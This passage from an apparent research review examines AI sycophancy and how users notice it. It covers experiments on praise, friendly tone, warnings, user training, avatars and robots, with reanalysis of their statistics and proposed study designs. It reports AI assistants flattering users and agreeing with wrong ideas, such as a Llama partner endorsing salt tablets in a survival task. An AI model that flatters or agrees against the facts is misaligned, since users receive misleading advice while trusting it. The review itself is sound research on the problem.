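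Biswas and Lin did not classify answers by praise, warmth or agreement, so their figures don't measure how often users notice sycophancy. People probably scrutinize sycophantic answers less than the average answer, since they have little reason to challenge an answer that supports them. That would make conversation records a poor guide to whether users notice sycophancy, because a user who silently discounts flattery looks the same as one who believes it.

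### Labels and warnings

If users rarely notice sycophancy themselves, the simplest remedy a developer could try is to make clear that the adviser is an AI. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 801 people in their second vignette experiment. Everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them.

People who believed that the reply came from an AI trusted it less, and the AI label lowered moral trust ratings by about 1.1 points on a 0-to-7 scale. But the label did not significantly change sycophancy's effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Lower trust in an avatar would therefore not prove that it had less influence.

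A label of this kind identifies the source but doesn't warn users that an assistant tends to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest research on disclaimers that do. Evidence from related warnings is discouraging. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which messages stayed persuasive even when readers knew that the messages were written by an AI or might be biased.

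A general warning could also do harm if it only made people more suspicious of all answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are sycophantic, and people flag answers as sycophantic at the invented rates given earlier for text. If a warning raises those rates to 80% of sycophantic answers and 40% of honest ones, people catch four more sycophantic answers but wrongly distrust 16 more honest ones.

### Training users

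Fan and colleagues tested a more active approach with 274 people. Some used LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the learner acts as a language model going through pre-training, fine-tuning and the preference stage. The tutorial includes examples of emotional appeals and manipulation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

Each participant then talked to an AI agent that tried to raise money for the charity Save the Children, get money for no specific cause, or steer the participant towards a featured hotel. No real money changed hands. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (p = 0.045). If the agents persuaded 50% of untrained participants, for example, they would persuade about 37% of trained participants. The confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from about two-thirds to almost zero.

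The success rate fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a legitimate charity. Fan and colleagues describe this as a general resistance to both manipulative and legitimate persuasion, which is closer to bias than to sensitivity. Some results suggested better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no specific cause, but these comparisons involved only part of the sample. Trained participants also rated the hotel agent as more truthful.

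The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI explained the fall in persuasion. It is also unclear whether the training would work against sycophancy. The agents made requests that people could resist, but a sycophantic assistant supports what the user already wants to do, so even a user trained to resist pressure may not feel pressured.

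The experiment on warmth produced similarly mixed evidence. Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not significantly less likely to accept its wrong answer or more likely to check. Some of their advantage may have come from choosing better among the other options. Other differences between participants could also explain the advantage, since the researchers did not assign people to learn about chatbots.

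### Showing when an assistant changes its position

An interface could instead point out sycophancy when it happens. In the conversation about driverless cars, it might show a note beside the second answer explaining that the assistant gave a balanced view earlier and changed it after the user expressed an opinion. This could improve sensitivity because the note would appear only when the assistant had changed its position. It would also help people using a voice assistant or an avatar, who cannot easily compare a spoken answer with an earlier one.

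The case for this remedy is still mostly theoretical. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring sycophantic assistants once they can see the sycophancy, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but their experiments did not test this. The tool would also have to recognise when an assistant has a good reason to revise its answer, such as new evidence from the user. If its notes marked every revision as suspect, people would again distrust honest answers.

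A display of changes would also miss much of the sycophancy in the experiment with novice programmers, because a chatbot could endorse a mistake in its first reply. Some of those students already had ways of dealing with sycophancy, such as asking a chatbot for alternatives or for the disadvantages of an idea. Others had less success. Bo and colleagues describe repeated questions such as "are you sure?" as futile, and one student told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation but found that it kept validating.

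### Noticing with and without a face

None of these experiments compared how often people notice sycophancy from assistants with and without a face. The nearest evidence concerns other changes in presentation. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies, when it was presented in a conversation rather than in static text. A chatbot and an avatar both hold conversations, though, so the difference between them may be smaller than the difference between conversation and static text.

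It is therefore uncertain whether a face would make users more or less likely to notice sycophancy. A friendly face will probably make people less suspicious of all answers if it works like friendly wording, but it will make them more suspicious if they treat enthusiasm as a sign of unreliability, as a few of the students did.

A direct test would present sycophantic and honest answers both as text and through an avatar, and ask people to identify the sycophantic ones. Some of the honest answers should agree with a user who is right. Otherwise, participants could score well by treating all agreement as sycophancy.

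A test of whether a face makes users less likely to notice sycophancy would need far more people than the experiment with novice programmers. If 29% of users noticed sycophancy in text, as in that experiment, and 19% noticed it with a face, researchers would need about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need groups with honest assistants to find out whether the face had changed people's ability to tell sycophantic assistants from honest ones or only how readily they suspect sycophancy.

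## Experiments that vary agreement and manner together

To find out whether an avatar amplifies the effect of sycophancy, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. A few studies have varied agreement together with the assistant's manner, using a cue that is easier to change than a body, such as praise, a friendly tone or an expression that mirrors the user's mood. Their results can be used to compare the effect of agreement across different manners, in the same way as with and without an avatar.

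### Praise and agreement about driverless cars

The over-agreeable answer about driverless cars comes from an experiment in which Sun and Wang had 224 people in the United States each chat by text with one of four versions of GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinion was almost evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% of people positive about the cars and 40% negative.

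Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Adaptive versions then took the participant's side, stressing only the benefits when the participant liked the cars and only the risks when the participant didn't. Consistent versions kept presenting both sides. Sun and Wang also instructed half of the assistants to be complimentary, with a warm tone and phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half to be neutral, without emotion or praise. A neutral, adaptive assistant might say "Available data supports your observation" and then list the data.

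Participants rated how artificial and insincere the assistant seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to give a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Consistent | Adaptive | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |

The interaction is

(3.55 − 4.03) − (4.09 − 3.71) = −0.86

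or about 0.6 standard deviations. Agreement made the neutral assistant seem more sincere and the complimentary one less so. Sun and Wang explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, since praise and agreement together can look like a tactic.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. Among those who used the complimentary, adaptive assistant, 26 expressed scepticism. One compared it to a "yes man" and wrote that "you tend not to take them seriously". The neutral, adaptive assistant had been instructed to agree, but one of its users doubted that its programming was the reason and thought it agreed because "I was making good points".

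### Three routes to trust

Sun and Wang used mediation analysis to estimate how these perceptions might affect trust. The method multiplies two numbers: how much the assistant's behaviour changes a perception, and how strongly that perception is associated with trust. For competence-based trust, also on a 7-point scale, they examined three routes:

- **Reactance** is the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be steering their thinking. It averaged 2.09 with adaptive assistants and 2.75 with consistent ones. Through this route, adapting raised trust by 0.25 points.
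- **Social presence** averaged 4.10 with complimentary assistants and 3.56 with neutral ones, which raised trust by 0.16 points.
- **Perceived authenticity** carried the interaction. The difference of −0.86 in authenticity corresponded to a difference of −0.16 in trust, so each point of authenticity was worth about 0.19 points of trust.

Adding these routes gives a rough comparison with the neutral, consistent assistant.

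| Assistant | Reactance | Social presence | Authenticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, adaptive | +0.25 | 0 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| Complimentary, consistent | 0 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.22 |
| Complimentary, adaptive | +0.25 | +0.16 | −0.03 | +0.38 |

The totals are only illustrative, because Sun and Wang estimated each route separately and the three perceptions overlap. They do show that a negative interaction does not necessarily make the flattering assistant the least trusted. Its total is slightly higher than the others, even though praise and agreement together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

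Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary assistants lose trust when they adapt, but this covers only the part of the effect that comes from how authentic the assistant seems. They don't report average trust ratings for the four groups, which would show the overall effect. The experiment also didn't control how authentic people found the assistant, so they may have called it authentic because they already trusted it.

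For affective trust, social presence contributed 0.27 points and reactance almost nothing (−0.01, 95% CI −0.07 to 0.04). Praise may therefore do more to increase people's attachment to an assistant, while agreement does more to increase their belief in its competence. An avatar that increases social presence might also mainly affect attachment.

### How far to believe the interaction

The interaction in authenticity is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the estimate is imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.66 to −0.06, so the true interaction could be very large or close to zero. Even if it equals the estimate, another experiment with 224 people would have only about a 57% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 385 people.

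The separate effects of adapting are even less certain. With the same standard errors, the fall in authenticity when a complimentary assistant adapts has a p-value of about 0.09, and the rise when a neutral one adapts has a p-value of about 0.19. Praise therefore probably changes how people see agreement, but these results don't show that agreement without praise seems sincere.

It is also unclear how much praise participants noticed. They rated the complimentary assistants 4.97 out of 7 on qualities such as "warm" and "complimentary", and the neutral ones 4.81. A pretest had found a wider gap, 5.22 against 4.52. Sun and Wang report that the 0.16-point difference was significant (p = 0.012), but this is inconsistent with their standard errors of 0.11 for each average, which imply that the difference could easily be chance.

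Experimenters can make sycophancy much more obvious than Sun and Wang did. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. The gap in Sun and Wang's experiment was only about 0.14 standard deviations, although the two ratings measured different things.

The questions may have obscured part of the contrast because they included "polite" and "affirmative", which also describe a neutral assistant that agrees. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a paper on warmth and personalisation in chatbots, cites research in which people who saw a chatbot as personalised also saw it as warm. Supporting someone's opinion could therefore make even a dry assistant seem friendly.

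The wording of the replies also mixed praise with agreement. In a sample conversation, the complimentary, consistent assistant told a sceptic, "You're absolutely right that human judgment is incredibly valuable". Praising someone's point usually means agreeing with at least some of it. The neutral assistants were more formal as well, so chattiness rather than praise could have caused the interaction.

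Participants' attitudes towards driverless cars did not change significantly on average (p = 0.40). This test is a poor measure of sycophancy's influence, because an assistant that strengthens everyone's opinion moves supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and these changes can cancel out.

Sun and Wang therefore also counted the people with an initial opinion who kept it or held it more strongly afterwards. With adaptive assistants, the proportion was 72.9% for the neutral version and 67.9% for the complimentary one. With consistent assistants, it was 57.1% for the neutral version and 60.4% for the complimentary one. This order fits the idea that agreement without compliments is the most persuasive, but with about 56 people in each group, even the largest difference could be due to chance. Counting people who kept the same opinion also makes it hard to tell persuasion from stubbornness.

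### A friendly tone in advice about conflicts

Trust followed a similar pattern in a larger experiment on personal conflicts, but people's judgement of the conflict did not. In the first vignette experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read a reply that was either approving or critical. The reply either had a neutral tone or had been rewritten by GPT-4o to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you".

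The appendix to the preprint gives a coefficient of 0.61 for sycophancy's effect on moral trust and −0.63 for its interaction with tone. The 0.61 must be the effect in a neutral tone rather than the average across both tones, because Cheng and colleagues separately report an average effect of 0.29, which is close to 0.61 − 0.63/2. The effect in a friendly tone is therefore 0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02. The other averages fit the same reading. The table gives the effects in points, on a 0-to-7 scale for trust and a 1-to-7 scale for the other ratings.

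| Rating | Effect of sycophancy, neutral tone | Effect of sycophancy, friendly tone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 | −0.63 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 | −0.38 |
| Wish to use the assistant again | +0.83 | +0.26 | −0.57 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.55 | −0.21 |

In the preprint, the interactions are significant only for moral trust and the wish to use the assistant again. When the tone was friendly, participants placed no more moral trust in the sycophantic assistant than in the critical one.

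Suspicion of flattery explains only part of this result. The friendly tone raised moral trust in the critical assistant by 0.41 points and lowered trust in the sycophantic one by about 0.22. About two-thirds of the interaction therefore came from friendliness making criticism more acceptable.

The wording of the replies may explain why. In one scenario, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The neutral critical reply called his actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might explain why his sister-in-law was not close to the family. The friendly version dropped that suggestion and added that he probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. The neutral sycophantic reply was already kind, calling the man "thoughtful", so a friendly tone had less to add.

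The evidence for the interactions is weaker in the published version, in *Science*. There, Cheng and colleagues correct for testing several outcomes, which reduces the risk of false positives, and only the interaction for moral trust remains significant. They report it as −0.57, with an interval from −1.14 to zero. In the preprint, the same figures appear for the wish to use the assistant again, so one version probably contains a copying error.

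Even the result for moral trust may depend on which tests the correction covers. The preprint's figures imply a p-value of about 0.02, the smallest of the six interactions tested. Correcting for those six tests alone would raise it to about 0.12, but it could be close to 0.05 if the correction also covered the main effects, many of which were highly significant.

In both versions, tone did not significantly change sycophancy's effect on judgements of the conflict. For feeling in the right, the preprint's interval for the interaction is −0.51 to 0.38, so a friendly tone changed sycophancy's effect of about two points by no more than roughly a quarter. The estimate for willingness to repair is less precise, and a friendly tone could have made that effect up to 50% larger.

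People can therefore lose some trust in a friendly sycophant without becoming less convinced that they are right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same pattern with warning labels. Its measures of how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict come from Cheng and colleagues.

### Degrees of validation

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, which leaves out the mild support that people often expect from a friend. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range with 1,003 people. Half read about personal conflicts and half about conflicts at work. The AI replies came in five levels:

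- critical
- neutral
- affirmative, with polite and limited support
- sycophantic, with strong approval and praise
- hyper-sycophantic, which glorified the user's point of view

Trust and perceived competence rose at first across these levels, then fell when validation became excessive. This could reconcile some of the results on sycophancy and trust. People may trust a sycophantic reply more than a condemning one but less than a moderately supportive one, so the apparent effect of sycophancy depends on which reply it is compared with.

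The inverted U supports the idea that obvious flattery arouses suspicion, but praise and agreement increased together, so people may have objected to the effusive tone, the one-sided advice or both. Participants also read a series of replies, so they could make comparisons that someone who uses only one assistant can't, and this probably made the most extreme replies stand out.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* can separate these reactions because it scores uncritical agreement separately from obsequiousness and excitement. In the experiment with highly sycophantic chatbots, people rated those chatbots higher on uncritical agreement than the less sycophantic ones, by 1.97 points when discussing moral questions and 1.53 when discussing personal ones. The gap was smaller in personal conversations mainly because people rated the less sycophantic chatbots higher there, at 3.04 compared with 2.39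 for moral questions. An experiment on avatars could use the separate scores to test whether a face changes how people perceive the agreement or only the enthusiasm.

### Emotional mimicry by AI companions

Both words and nonverbal cues can convey a friendly manner, but nonverbal cues are closer to what an avatar adds. Lee, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI companions’ sycophancy and emotional mimicry on consumers’ continuance intention*, varied sycophancy and emotional mimicry in an online experiment with 636 people in China. An AI companion that mimics emotions reflects the user's own, for instance by seeming sad when the user is sad.

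Less sycophantic companions gave people better social support, which increased their wellbeing and intention to keep using the companion. Mimicry reduced the harm that sycophancy did to emotional support (the sense that someone cares) but not to informational support (useful advice and facts).

For emotional support, this interaction has the opposite sign to those for authenticity and moral trust. In an invented example, people without mimicry rate the emotional support of an honest companion at 5.0 and of a sycophantic one at 4.4. With mimicry, the ratings are 5.1 and 4.9. Sycophancy lowers the rating by 0.6 points without mimicry and by 0.2 with it, an interaction of +0.4. The sycophantic companion still rates lower than the honest one, but the difference is smaller with mimicry.

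A less worrying possible explanation for the same interaction is that mimicry makes an honest companion seem less supportive, for example if it looks as angry as the user while saying that the user is in the wrong. The gap between the two companions would then shrink even if mimicry did not improve ratings of the sycophantic one. Average ratings for all four conditions would distinguish the two explanations, but the abstract reports only the direction of the effects.

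The abstract also describes the mimicry only as "nonverbal expression", which could mean an animated face, a still picture or an emoji beside the text. An animated face would make the experiment a fairly direct test of part of an avatar, while an emoji would make it more like the experiments on friendly wording.

Lee and colleagues found that sycophancy reduced support, but in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better understood by a sycophantic assistant than by a neutral one. Lee and colleagues may have made their companion's sycophancy more blatant, or people may want different things from a companion and an adviser. Culture could also matter. Cheng and colleagues note that preferences for humanlike AI vary between cultures and that their results from the United States may not apply elsewhere.

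### Whether tone can stand in for a face

The experiments with words suggest that friendliness can reduce the trust gained by agreement, while the experiment on mimicry suggests that a nonverbal cue can reduce the damage done by sycophancy. One possible reason is that a user who is told an ordinary remark is brilliant can judge that the compliment is undeserved. A sympathetic expression contains no claim to check, so it may make a companion seem caring without drawing attention to the flattery. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, topics and measured outcomes, any of which could explain the opposite effects.

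Mimicry did not protect informational support, which suggests a limit to this masking. A sad expression may make a companion's sympathy more believable, but it doesn't add facts or arguments to empty advice. A face might therefore help a sycophantic assistant more when the user has had a quarrel than when the user asks a factual question, which fits Sundar's prediction about emotional and objective topics.

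A friendly tone and a face can both make an assistant seem more like a person. Sun and Wang's complimentary assistants increased social presence, which is also one of the main effects of adding an avatar. But changing the tone means changing the wording, which can change the advice, as it did in the reply about the pregnancy. An assistant with a face can deliver exactly the same words as a text assistant. Users also see the face before the assistant has agreed with anything, so they may form an impression of its sincerity before they have any reason to suspect flattery.

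Praise may also stand out more in text because, as Sun and Wang point out, people rely more on wording when they read than when they talk face to face. An avatar's expression could weaken the suspicion found in text by making "what a thoughtful perspective" seem sincere, or increase it if the smile looks like one more attempt to please. Sun and Wang's finding would suggest an increase if it extends to avatars.

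None of these experiments tested an avatar that smiles while agreeing with the user in a neutral way. Neutrally expressed agreement seemed most authentic in Sun and Wang's experiment, and the smile would add warmth. This combination matters for developers who try to reduce sycophancy mainly by removing effusive praise, because the remaining agreement could be harder to recognise.

To test these possibilities, researchers would need to vary stance, praise and the presence of a face separately, which takes eight conditions. The wording should be identical with and without the face. If a face works like added praise, it should reduce trust in an assistant that agrees with the user, even when the wording is plain. If it works like emotional mimicry, it should make effusive agreement seem more caring without making the advice seem more useful.

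## Experiments with sycophantic agents that have a body

An experiment in Singapore comes closest to showing how people react when a sycophantic assistant has a face. Participants thought less of the assistant with the face than of a text version, and more of them complained that it agreed too easily. This suggests that giving a sycophantic assistant a face may backfire, but only 20 people took part, and the two versions differed in more than the face. Studies of flattering cartoon characters and agreeable robots only partly support this idea.

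### The survival experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 20 students aged 20 to 30 at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Each student imagined two plane crashes, one in a desert and one in the winter woods of northern Minnesota. For each crash, the student ranked 15 items by importance for survival, discussed the problem with an AI partner for as long as they liked, and submitted a final answer. Half the students started with the desert and half with the woods.

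Both partners ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In the desert task, students typed to a MetaHuman, a lifelike digital character that stood in a desert scene and answered aloud. In the woods task, the replies appeared as text. The researchers delivered each sentence as soon as the model produced it, because people can take a slow reply as a sign of dishonesty.

The two partners had almost the same instructions. Each was to play a middle-aged American man who knew little about survival but trusted his intuition, and the instructions added that "the user will have to be quite convincing to change your mind". Despite this, the partners often dropped their opinions at once, praised the students excessively and agreed even with wrong suggestions. When one student said that a flashlight mattered less than water and salt, the partner replied that the student was "totally on the right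 track" and wrongly called salt tablets essential.

After each discussion, the students rated their partner on 35 adjectives from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues averaged the ratings into six scales.

| Scale | Example adjectives | Face | Text | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | intelligent, expert | 3.54 | 4.26 | 0.01 |
| Character | sincere, truthful | 4.51 | 4.88 | 0.16 |
| Sociability | friendly, likable | 4.82 | 5.18 | 0.06 |
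| Dynamism | engaging, talkative | 4.26 | 4.60 | 0.12 |
| Dominance | assertive, forceful | 3.31 | 3.29 | 0.87 |
| Submissiveness | yielding, timid | 4.00 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Only the difference in competence is statistically significant, and a strict correction for testing six scales would raise its p-value to about 0.06. The results on the other five scales are not good evidence that the partners seemed alike, because an experiment with 20 people could reliably detect only gaps of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. That standard deviation is of the differences between each student's two ratings.

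The students' written answers favoured the text partner more clearly. Seventeen found the text partner useful for the task, compared with eight for the partner with the face. Sixteen would work with the text partner again, compared with eleven for the other. The gap in usefulness is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact p-value depends on how many students gave different answers for the two partners, but the totals put it between about 0.004 and 0.035.

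Six students complained that the partner with the face would not push back, and two said the same of the text partner. One wrote of the man on the screen that "he gave just my own [opinions] back to me". A comment on the text partner described similar behaviour more kindly: "I found them agreeable." The same calculation gives a p-value of at least 0.125 for the difference in complaints, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

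### Whether the face made agreement seem insincere

Sun and Wang found that agreement seems less authentic when it comes with praise. Wang and colleagues build on this finding to explain their own results. They propose that a body has the same effect, because praise and a body are both humanlike cues. A humanlike partner who agrees with everything may seem to be pretending, which would make it less credible.

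Some of the ratings fit this theory. Students found the two partners about equally "friendly", but rated the one with the face significantly lower on "likable" and "enjoyable". They may have noticed its friendliness but doubted it was genuine.

Doubts about sincerity explain the other ratings less well. The character scale includes "sincere", "truthful" and "trustworthy", so such doubts should have lowered it the most, but it fell by 0.37 points, about half as much as competence. No item measured flattery or excessive agreement directly, though "defends own beliefs" and "yielding" came close. Scores on the scales that contain these two items were almost identical for the two partners.

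Students may have seen the same amount of agreement in both partners and minded it more from the one with the face, which would support the theory. They may also have judged him useless rather than insincere, because a partner who repeats your ideas cannot improve your ranking. One student called him helpful but wanted him to have "his own perspective and stick to it".

The text partner may also have been less sycophantic. One student said it was not a sycophant because it had refused to prioritise the pistol when the student joked about it. The model wrote new replies in each conversation, about different items in a different setting, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often each partner gave in to the students. The students who complained more about the partner with the face may have done so because it was more sycophantic.

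### Other differences between the partners

Every student who saw the face was discussing the desert, so changing the order of the tasks does not separate the effect of the face from the effect of the topic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the result. Singapore is hot all year, so the students may have known more about surviving heat than cold and recognised bad advice about the desert more easily.

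They also concede that only one partner was visibly male. This difference may have mattered less, since the text partner was also instructed to play a man, and at least one student called it "he".

The voice is a more likely cause. The mismatch between a synthetic voice and a lifelike face can make a character seem eerie. Speech is also a poor format for ranking 15 items, because listeners cannot look back at what the partner said about each item. That could explain why so many more students found the text partner useful, even if they did not mind the other partner's agreement.

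The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues never varied sycophancy. Both partners were sycophantic, so the experiment provides only half of the comparison needed to detect an interaction:

avatar sycophantic − text sycophantic = 3.54 − 4.26 = −0.72

The interaction also depends on how the face affects ratings of an honest partner. If the face would also have lowered the honest partner's rating by 0.72 points relative to text, the interaction is zero and sycophancy had nothing to do with the result. If it would have raised that rating by 0.4 points, close to the average in older experiments, the interaction is −1.12 and the backfire is large.

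Wang and colleagues reason that sycophancy could explain the reversal, because embodiment usually helped in earlier studies and most of those studies did not use language models. But more fluent text-only partners could also explain it, because adding a face to them helps less.

The researchers also did not measure reliance, so students with a low opinion of the man on the screen might still have relied on him, for example by keeping the salt tablets.

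### Flattering cartoon characters and voices

Some older experiments varied both flattery and the computer's form. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Eun-Ju Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer they knew could be wrong. The computer gave all of them factual feedback and also praised some of them for their performance. Some participants read its messages beside a cartoon character, and others heard them in a synthetic voice.

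Flattery improved people's impressions of the computer only when it had the character, and only among women. But flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to adopt its suggestions.

The first result may not show that the character amplified the effect of flattery, because the comparison was with speech rather than plain text. Fogg and Nass had already found that flattery worked without a character. Lee suggests that synthetic speech suppresses social responses to computers, which could explain the difference even if the character added nothing.

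A more natural voice did not change this in a later version of the game. In *The more humanlike, the better* (2010), participants heard either synthetic speech or recordings of a human voice, and the human voice did not amplify the effects of flattery. Only people who were less analytical or relied more on intuition rated the computer more highly and followed more of its suggestions when it used the human voice. For these people, the voice seems to have increased trust in general.

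*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) reports two further experiments. In the first, cartoon characters improved people's overall opinion of the computer. Less analytical participants were also less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, but more analytical participants were not. This is surprising if suspicion comes from careful thought.

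The second experiment gives more support to that idea. Participants found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that gave generic comments, but they doubted its claims more and dismissed its answers more often. The doubts disappeared when participants had to do another task at the same time, apparently because suspicion takes attention.

A talking face could therefore make people less likely to suspect flattery simply by distracting them, as Sundar's work on interfaces also implies. Lee did not test this, because a separate task distracted the participants, not the character. A face that people stop noticing after a minute may not distract them at all.

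These experiments varied praise and not agreement, and someone who resists a flattering computer's suggestion might still welcome its agreement.

### Robots that agree or disagree

Robots are the most physical form of embodiment, and language models now let them converse fluently. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a scoping review from a 2026 conference on human–robot interaction, covers 23 historical and modern studies. Scoping reviews map a field and do not necessarily combine results into an average effect. This one describes dimensions of sycophancy and ways to measure it, and calls for research on whether sycophantic robots could gain too much trust and influence people's decisions.

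*When the Robot Says “No”* reports an experiment in which 241 participants gave their opinions to Pepper, a humanoid robot that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. When Pepper disagreed, people trusted it less, thought it less expert and were less willing to share personal data with it. When it agreed, it scored no better on these measures than when it stayed neutral.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in text, so in both cases people seem to have penalised disagreement rather than rewarded agreement. The robot's body did not obviously change that, although there was no text version of Pepper to compare it with.

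This pattern suggests another way in which amplification could arise. People may take disagreement harder from someone in front of them than from text. In an invented example, an honest text assistant has an average trust rating of 4.8 and a sycophantic one 5.0, while an honest avatar has 4.5 and a sycophantic one 5.0. The interaction is

(5.0 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.8) = +0.3

even though people trust the sycophantic avatar no more than the sycophantic text. The avatar has only made honesty more costly. That would still be a problem, because it would give developers a reason to make avatars more agreeable. Researchers therefore need to report all four averages and not just the interaction.

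Pepper's reaction also had the same effect for human-centred and technical topics. This result does not support Sundar's prediction that human cues matter more for emotional subjects, though discussing a human-centred topic is different from getting advice after a quarrel.

### Motives and mistakes

Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that a humanlike appearance makes people suspect a motive for agreement. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) tested a similar assumption in five studies of service robots and human staff in shops. People thought humans flattered them for selfish reasons and praised them with good intentions, but they saw little motive behind a robot's comments. They were therefore more receptive to flattery from robots but preferred praise from humans.

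Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes changed the motives that people inferred and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery. Giving it a humanlike appearance did not change the inferred motives. People may therefore feel little suspicion of a robot that only looks human, and more of one that seems to have a mind.

If this result applies to assistants, the wording of the replies matters more than the face. In the Singapore experiment, the partner who endorsed salt tablets said he had been "getting caught up in the excitement", and text can describe a state of mind like this just as well as an avatar can. But shoppers expect compliments from sales staff, and they may judge an adviser differently.

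A body could also affect how people react once they discover an assistant has misled them. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust* describes an experiment at Drexel University in which 50 people made joint decisions with Pepper. The robot either gave sound advice or interrupted people and made illogical suggestions. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact with one group, while for another it stayed motionless.

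The robot's errors reduced both trust and reliance whether or not it was expressive. According to a second article, Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, people seemed to take the expressive robot's mistakes more as personal offences than as technical faults. The researchers treat the extra penalty for the expressive robot's mistakes as an exploratory finding.

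De Visser and colleagues had instead found that trust declined more slowly when an adviser was more humanlike. The type of error may explain the difference, since their advisers gradually became less reliable, while Pepper was sometimes rude. If users who discover flattery see it as closer to rudeness than to incompetence, a body would increase the loss of trust, but neither experiment tested this.

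### Flattery without words

Unlike text, an avatar can also please people through movement. Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* describes an experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee in which a virtual character copied some listeners' head movements after a four-second delay. These listeners found the character more persuasive than other listeners did, and they did not realise it was copying them. They were also less likely to turn so far that they lost sight of the character.

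The copying did not change the character's arguments, so it was not stance adaptation. It resembles the mimicry in Lee and colleagues' experiment on AI companions, where reflecting the user's emotions reduced the harm that sycophancy did to emotional support. The two results suggest that an avatar could gain influence through signals people don't recognise as flattery, even if spoken flattery makes them wary.

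The male avatar in the Singapore experiment had a face that was animated automatically to match his speech, but Wang and colleagues do not describe him mimicking the students. An avatar designed to copy its users might do better.

### The design of a decisive test

To test whether an avatar amplifies the effect of sycophancy on trust or makes it backfire, researchers would randomly assign people to honest text, sycophantic text, an honest avatar or a sycophantic avatar. They would keep the wording the same with and without the avatar.

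Keeping the wording identical is easy in a scripted exchange but difficult in a live one, because each user writes something different. One solution is to have the same model write every reply, with no information about whether software will display the reply or have the avatar speak it. For the honest and sycophantic versions, researchers could adapt Naveed and Fain's instructions, which produced large differences in a benchmark. Naveed and Fain's participants averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges per discussion with every version, so participants in a new experiment would probably get similar amounts of advice from each.

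Several other changes would remove the problems in the Singapore experiment:

- Equal numbers of people should use the avatar for the desert and for the woods.
- A voice without a face should be a third form of presentation, to separate the effects of the two.
- The avatar should have a transcript beside it, so that everyone can reread the advice. A further group without the transcript could show how much rereading matters.
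- The avatar should nod and smile equally often in its honest and sycophantic versions.

The survival task could then measure reliance as well as trust. Suppose many people rank salt tablets too highly at first. The sycophantic partner would endorse that choice, and the honest one would explain why it is wrong. Researchers could record where people put the tablets in their final ranking, how confident they are and whether they check when given the chance. If the face amplifies sycophancy's effect on reliance, the difference in errors between people with sycophantic partners and people with honest ones should be larger when the partners have a face.

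A test like this needs many people. If δ is the size of the interaction in standard deviations, the number needed in each condition is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 4 comes from the four averages in the interaction, the 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

| Size of interaction (δ) | People per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
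| 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.3 | 349 | 1,396 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 504 |

An interaction of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target, and a study needs 3,136 people to detect it. For moral trust, Cheng and colleagues found an interaction between sycophancy and a friendly tone of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, judging by their standard errors. Early estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large, so it is safer to plan for a smaller interaction.

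Small experiments can mislead even when they measure behaviour. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a robot running on a language model tried to persuade people to move resources to the option they had given the least, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. People complied in 9 of 12 attempts when the robot wore clothes and had knowledge about itself, and in 6 of 12 when it had neither. Even if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

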